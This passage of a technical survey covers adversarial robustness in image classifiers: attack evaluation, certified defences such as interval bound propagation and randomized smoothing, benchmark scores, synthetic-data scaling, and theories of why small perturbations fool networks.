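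AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for permitted models. A k-winners-take-all network with a reported accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced that to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. RobustBench also lists the lowest known accuracy for each model. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand. Of the four defences tested both by them and with AutoAttack, they completely broke two that AutoAttack only partly broke.

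### Interval bound propagation

Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that none exist within the budget around a given image. Exact methods, such as the mixed-integer programming that Wong and colleagues used on a small MNIST network, always determine whether one exists but don't scale to large networks. Conservative methods scale better because they don't have to decide every case. They either prove that the prediction is safe or are inconclusive.

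Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest conservative methods. It replaces each pixel value with the range it could take under attack, then calculates a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can change the label.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.05. Their ranges are then 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.45. One hidden unit adds the pixels, giving 0.9 to 1.1, and another subtracts the second from the first, giving 0.1 to 0.3. ReLU changes neither range. If the correct class's lead is the first unit minus the second minus 0.5, it is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. Because the lead stays positive, this proves that no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

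With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the image. The prediction is still safe, because the lead simplifies to twice the second pixel minus 0.5, which never falls below 0.1. The calculated minimum is too low because the method combines the first unit's lowest value with the second's highest, and no single image produces both. Such errors build up over many layers.

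In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by training networks on the worst case that the ranges allow, using a carefully chosen schedule. The networks adapted so that the ranges became tight. This gave the best certified accuracy at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. They also certified a model on a downscaled version of ImageNet.

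A network's provable accuracy can be very close to its measured accuracy under attack. The most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested had been trained to be certifiable. At ε = 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. On CIFAR-10 with larger perturbation budgets, they found that certified methods were not yet competitive with adversarial training.

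### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify large networks because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns any base classifier into a "smoothed" one, which answers with the class that the base classifier gives most often when random Gaussian noise covers the image. To certify an image:

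1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 more noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Use the count to compute a cautious lower bound p on the candidate's true probability.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

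The proof considers the worst base classifier that still gives the candidate with probability p. This classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation δ. Adding δ lowers the candidate's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the base classifier. Because step 3 relies on sampling, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues limit to 0.1%.

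They certified the following shares of a sample of 500 ImageNet images, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a certificate of radius 0.5 covers changes of only up to about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certifies regions of other shapes, along with negative results on the method's limits.

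Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds and 100 noisy copies, though the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often. A certificate covers only changes within its budget, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger exceeds that budget.

### Automated testing up to 2026

Later researchers have tried to automate more of the attacker's work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that chooses its own combination of attacks from AutoAttack's components. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026) presents a framework with more than 50 attacks and a quick screening stage. When the screen flagged gradient masking, it was right 92% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how much masking it missed. The framework's fast robustness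 score ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, equivalent to ordering about nine in ten pairs of models the same way.

Talluri also reviews recent evidence that standard scores are too high. Some settings of TRADES mask gradients. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up inputs before classification, failed once attackers computed its gradients correctly and sampled enough of its randomness. The random defences of 2018 had failed in much the same way. One newer attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. These results are a strong argument against relying on any fixed set of attacks. Proofs depend on software too, and a test suite exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

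Language-model agents may weaken the claim that adaptive attacks need a human designer. According to Talluri, a 2025 benchmark found that the best agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Models have improved greatly since then, so agents' success rates are probably higher now.

Another criticism concerns the choice of threat model. Talluri also summarises a test of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. This is good evidence that a score for one norm is a poor guide to robustness against other kinds of change, but it doesn't make the score wrong for the norm it covers.

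In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of robustness that involves no attack. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels and check how well its edges line up with those in the image, on the hypothesis that robust models respond to stable shapes. With ten unlabelled images per model, ranking 14 classifiers took 18 seconds, while AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for one large model. Across 38 models, the measure ranked 83.72% of pairs in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

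The measure is accurate enough for a first screening, the use Wang and colleagues suggest, but it still puts about one pair in six in the reverse order. They acknowledge that the theoretical link between aligned edges and robustness is still an open question. Because they judged the measure by its agreement with attacks, their results can't show that it detects weaknesses those attacks miss.

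## How robust are adversarially trained image models now, and at what cost?

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers now label about three quarters of test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 44% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. The best ordinary classifiers get more than 99% of unaltered images right, so the problem remains unsolved even on this small dataset. Adversarial training also tends to make networks less accurate on unaltered images.

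### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was a wide residual network with 73.71% robust accuracy, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% for a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and RobustBench does not list their model.

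| Year | Model | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary wide residual network | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Wide residual network | Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Wide residual network | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
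| 2023 | Modified wide residual network | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (Wu, Song and colleagues) | Synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, by adding an operation to the finished network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The operation removes small deviations of each internal feature from its average, which small perturbations tend to cause. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore lists the modified network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But the operation also hides gradients useful to an attacker. RobustBench reports that accuracy falls to 73.10% when the attacker approximates those gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. This is slightly below the 73.71% of the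 original network.

Scores are much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same image size. The top model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy, and the vision transformer reached 44.07%.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best model in Bunzel's tables has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. It also uses the MeanSparse operation, so the robust figure may be a few points too high. Larger training sets have produced higher scores. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported that a giant vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion web images, beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. In October 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% under AutoAttack. If that result used the usual budget, robust accuracy on ImageNet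 is now close to that on CIFAR-10, though against perturbations half as large.

### Synthetic training images

Most of the improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2020 has come from more training data. On RobustBench, a wide residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width reaches 57.14% robust accuracy after training on the original 50,000 images, 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images made in 2021, and 70.69% with 50 million images from a better generator in 2023. The training recipes also differ a little among the three entries.

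The newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps. Researchers train them only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. The generated images still vary in ways that the originals do not, and each one gives the classifier another ε-ball to fit.

Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect directly by changing the share of synthetic images in each training batch. They used a medium-sized vision transformer and kept everything else fixed:

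| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the first row probably overstates the benefit for other architectures. Still, a network trained without real photographs did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture. Similarly, a wide residual network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

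The quality of the generated images also affects how best to use extra computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues compared seven generators using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, with 0 meaning no difference. The generators' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. With the worst images, it was best to use the extra computing power mostly for a larger network, while with good ones it was best to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

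By that standard, earlier record-holding models were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computing power as a previous record-holder with 267 million. The smaller network was trained on more images and scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

Larger networks and longer training help once there is enough data. The medium-sized transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, and a larger one trained for equally long scored 72.17%. Training the medium-sized one three times as long raised its score to 72.52%. Wu, Song and colleagues got their 74.97% by training the larger one five times as long. For comparison, the best transformer from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) scores 57.58% on RobustBench.

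### Robust overfitting

Synthetic data also reduces robust overfitting, the late decline that Robey and colleagues saw in their PGD-trained network. During adversarial training on the original images alone, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

A likely reason is memorisation. The network trains on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times, with a new perturbation each time. A large network can learn the right label for the whole ε-ball around each training image without learning a rule that works for the balls around new images.

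The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, or keeping the best checkpoint. Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) found that early stopping let PGD training match nearly all the methods said to improve on it. Their network has 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for the TRADES network, but it is also wider. Averaging the weights from different stages of training also helps, but a network can still overfit late in training.

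With enough synthetic images, a network rarely or never sees the same one twice, so there is much less to memorise. Wu, Song and colleagues did not use early stopping and tested the last version of each network, including the one that scored 74.97%. They used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. This also discourages memorisation, but it added only about half a percentage point to robust accuracy.

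More data does not always prevent overfitting. On ImageNet, Wu, Huang and colleagues found that oscillating training loss led to overfitting even with synthetic images, and they had to change the training procedure to reduce it.

### How many examples does robustness require?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a theoretical reason to expect this need for data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They noticed that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but fewer than half of attacked test images. They then studied a simple model in which they could compare exactly how much data ordinary and robust accuracy require.

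The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d input values. Each example is:

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is an unknown vector whose entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each entry of an input has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4), so when d is large, the noise in any single entry is much larger than the signal. A classifier that adds up all the entries with suitable weights can still do well, because most of the noise cancels. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single training example is enough to learn weights that give an error below 1% on clean inputs.

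Weights copied from one noisy example are not robust. An attacker gains more against a linear classifier when its weights are larger, and these weights are large mainly because of the noise. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attacker gains less. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as ε²√d. With ε fixed, inputs with 100 times as many dimensions require about ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better.

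We can infer little from this result about how many photographs CIFAR-10 requires, because photographs don't follow the two Gaussian distributions it assumes. The result also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every input is either +1 or −1, and found that applying a threshold to each input removes the need for extra examples. This is consistent with the thresholds that the robust MNIST network learned.

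The extra examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, then added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10, using an ordinary classifier to guess their labels. Their network has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench, both higher than with PGD training or TRADES without extra data.

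### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would score after ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference between these two scores for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary classifier of any design.

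| Benchmark | Models | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust against best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy gets 4 images in 100 wrong. A loss of 7.59 points nearly triples that to about 12.

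Bunzel compared 94 of the 184 matched models with a related architecture because their own had no published score after ordinary training. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact match and the mean accuracy loss for those is 3.5 points smaller. The CIFAR-10 average also includes every leaderboard entry since 2018, even four defences with robust accuracy below 2%.

Recent models lose less clean accuracy. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinary wide residual network on RobustBench. But the ordinary network was trained without synthetic images, and adding them might have raised its accuracy too. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data reaches 99.50%. Nobody in this comparison trained the same network on the same data with and without adversarial examples, so the comparison can't show exactly how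 much of the loss comes from adversarial training itself.

### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case where the most accurate classifier is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. In such a case, more data would not remove the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness.

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Suppose p is 95%, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features.

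A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can't flip the strong feature, because it is either +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The classifier that averages the weak features then has only 0.13% accuracy, while the one that uses the strong feature still has 95%.

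Combining the features does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most:

δ · p / (1 − p)

For 99% clean accuracy, this is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples, and a classifier that makes mistakes on only 1% of all examples can follow it in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, an example with a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones looks just like those cases, so the classifier again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Since the strong feature is right in 95% of examples, accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

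The proof holds regardless of how much data the classifier learns from. However, it assumes that the attacker can reverse features that the most accurate classifier needs, and it doesn't show whether this is true of photographs.

### Replies to the conflict

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image in real datasets and the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was about 0.21. Two ε-balls of radius 0.031 overlap only if their centres are within 0.062 of each other, so the balls around images of different classes don't overlap, and a function exists that gives every image in the dataset the right label throughout its ball. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than from the data.

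This shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these images, but not that anyone can learn one from 50,000 examples. A function that fits the known images could still be wrong on new ones, as happens in robust overfitting.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that the trade-off between the two comes from how robustness is defined. The usual objective rewards making the same prediction throughout the ε-ball, even where the true class probabilities should change a little. Their objective lets the predictions change with those probabilities. The results on RobustBench are mixed. Their smaller network gained 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy over an earlier network of the same size that also used a million synthetic images. In the same comparison, their larger network gained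 0.5 points of clean accuracy but lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

Experiments with large amounts of synthetic data are better evidence that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. In tests by Wu, Song and colleagues, clean and robust accuracy rose together as the share of synthetic images increased. When they trained with 50 million synthetic images, raising the weight that TRADES puts on robustness from 2 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.22% to 70.69%. In the original TRADES experiments on 50,000 images, by contrast, a higher weight had always increased robustness.

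Another approach is to run a robust network and an ordinary one together and mix their outputs. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Mixing reduces the loss of clean accuracy without changing how either network is trained, but every prediction requires running both.

### Scaling laws and the 90% plateau

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) examined whether more data and computing power could make image models fully robust. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the loss function, the number of attack steps and whether they used a million synthetic images. Synthetic data, the loss function and network size were the best predictors of robust accuracy.

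They then took the best network at each level of computing power and fitted a curve:

accuracy = C × (compute)^0.01

With an exponent this small, ten times as much computing power multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computing power.

This forecast was too pessimistic, since better and more plentiful synthetic images soon raised scores by several points. Bartoldson and colleagues included both in their scaling law. With perfect synthetic images, it has the form:

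loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is what remains however large they get. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants to networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million images. The law accurately predicted the loss for two generators left out of the fit. It also guided the design of their 73.71% network, which sorts tiny images into ten classes. Training that network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by their estimates more than a fortieth of what it took to train Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

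E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so the law predicts a plateau there. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human-level performance, which they also put at about 90%, would require roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards. That is up to a billion times more compute than their largest training run used, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It is safer to conclude that these methods can't reach 90% at any realistic scale.

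They then investigated why a plateau might exist. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy was 90.46%. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31% on the same task. The three people did much better on the original versions of these images, so the perturbations had confused them too.

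Some of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. The more widely quoted figure of about 10% is the human error rate, which includes mistakes on valid images. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and average human accuracy is 96.46%.

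The close match between the predicted plateau and human accuracy may be partly a coincidence. Human accuracy was measured on only three people, all from the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so their score does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. The share of invalid images probably depends on which network is attacked, because earlier research found that attacks on robust networks are better at fooling people. But the study shows that a perfect score at ε = 8/255 is the wrong goal, since some permitted perturbations change what the picture shows.

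### Progress since 2024

The 2025 vision transformer improved on the 2024 record by 1.26 points, which suggests that the scaling law for wide residual networks doesn't fully carry over to other architectures. The transformer is still about 15 points below the plateau. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

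Much current research tries to improve smaller networks instead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to a ResNet-18 that learns to weaken the internal signals an attack exploits. The module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.28% to 47.28%. Two older modules in the same tests improved accuracy under PGD and slightly lowered it under AutoAttack. On RobustBench, a similar 18-layer network without such a module has 58.50% robust accuracy after training on 100 million synthetic images.

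## Why do small perturbations fool deep networks?

The linear explanation shows how thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in a network's score. But it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people can't see, or why separately trained networks often respond to the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that some adversarial examples lie where the loss is far from linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

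Later explanations look for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, in the training data, or in the way networks store information.

### High-dimensional geometry

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a classifier labels less than half of this cube's volume "cat", the rest fills more than half. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point is a short distance from any region that large. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

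Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that turns this into a bound. Take a random image from a class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example exists within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least:

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

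U is the highest value of the class's probability density, which is 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the whole cube. In that case, the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so a distance of 1 is enough for images of any size. A distance of 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 4.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Spread over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, it changes each value by only about 0.7 steps. By this argument, larger images should be easier to attack.

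The bound is useful only when U is small. If all cat images lay in a cube with sides of 0.99 instead of 1, U would be at least 1/0.99³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion. The bound would then be far below zero, so it would guarantee nothing.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both the prediction and the assumption by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the content. As resolution increased, adversarial examples became easier to construct, as predicted, for both ordinary and more robust networks. But the share of the cube that each class occupied shrank exponentially, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem can't explain the result. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the interplay of geometry and data or in the networks' architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep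 learning theory, also concludes that concentration probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

In a newer geometric account, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence exceeded 90%. They then estimated the samples' dimension with the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10.

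A class region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. In a simplified model with an ellipsoidal region, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose to the maximum. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with lower-dimensional class regions would be more robust, and this held across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had class regions with far more dimensions than the set of real photographs has.

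This correlation describes vulnerable networks better than it explains how they become vulnerable. The measurement may also be partly circular. Random noise already varies in every dimension, so if a small change is enough to make the network confidently classify any noise image as a cat, the resulting samples will also vary in nearly every dimension.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

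Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come largely from the data. Networks learn whatever patterns predict the label, and some of these are faint and easily disrupted. On this view, a perturbation that changes a network's prediction from dog to cat adds a pattern that occurs in photographs of cats, although people don't notice it.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

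E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs but stops being predictive under small adversarial perturbations. A robust feature need not be meaningful to people. For example, a large yellow square that appeared only on speed-limit signs in the training data would be a robust feature.

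If this account is right, removing non-robust features from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not remove them directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x and record the activity it produces in the network's last hidden layer.
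3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
4. Change the second image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activity as x.
5. Save the result with x's label, and repeat for every training image.
6. Train a new network on the saved images in the ordinary way.

Any features the robust network ignores come from the randomly picked image, so they are unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset the same way but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

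| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network was trained without adversarial examples, yet it classified almost half of the test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.25. It was still much less robust than an adversarially trained network. The result also holds when the new network has a different architecture from the network used to filter the images, so the filtered images do not simply encode the filtering network's weights.

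### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment is the more surprising one. If adversarial perturbations contain real features of the target class, a network should be able to learn the class from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image and choose a wrong target class for it.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to the target class.
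4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label, and repeat for every training image.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the saved images only.
6. Test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. In one version, the target class was random. The other used the next class on CIFAR-10's list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every bird "cat". The researchers also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

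| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is stronger evidence than the 63.3%, because in the next-class version a network that learned from the visible objects would call every clean cat a deer and score close to zero. The actual network gave clean CIFAR-10 images the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. It could have learned to recognize real cats only from the nearly invisible perturbations on pictures of birds.

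When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to create the perturbations, the result reversed. The new network assigned the correct label to 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so the ones made with it contained little information about the target class.

The account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class dataset, and those that reached higher clean accuracy were easier to fool with adversarial examples made on the original network.

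### Replies to the features account

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two respondents who were initially sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the mislabelling experiment.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether faint traces of robust features might explain the results. PGD can make an image slightly more cat-like in ways people would recognise, and with random targets nothing in the data counteracts that faint signal. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but in the next-class version it reached only 6.81%. Leakage therefore explains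 some of the random-target result but apparently none of the next-class result.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran modified PGD so that each step pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten other networks correct. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD examples fooled it 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with the modified examples, the new network gave 2.5% of clean images the correct label and 75.9% the shifted label.

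Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can make a network vulnerable even when the dataset has no fragile features. Each image in the dataset is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data left the network robust.

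Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that adversarial examples can also be bugs. They had meant only that fixing bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples exploit features that help on ordinary images. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which supports the link they had drawn between transfer and shared features.

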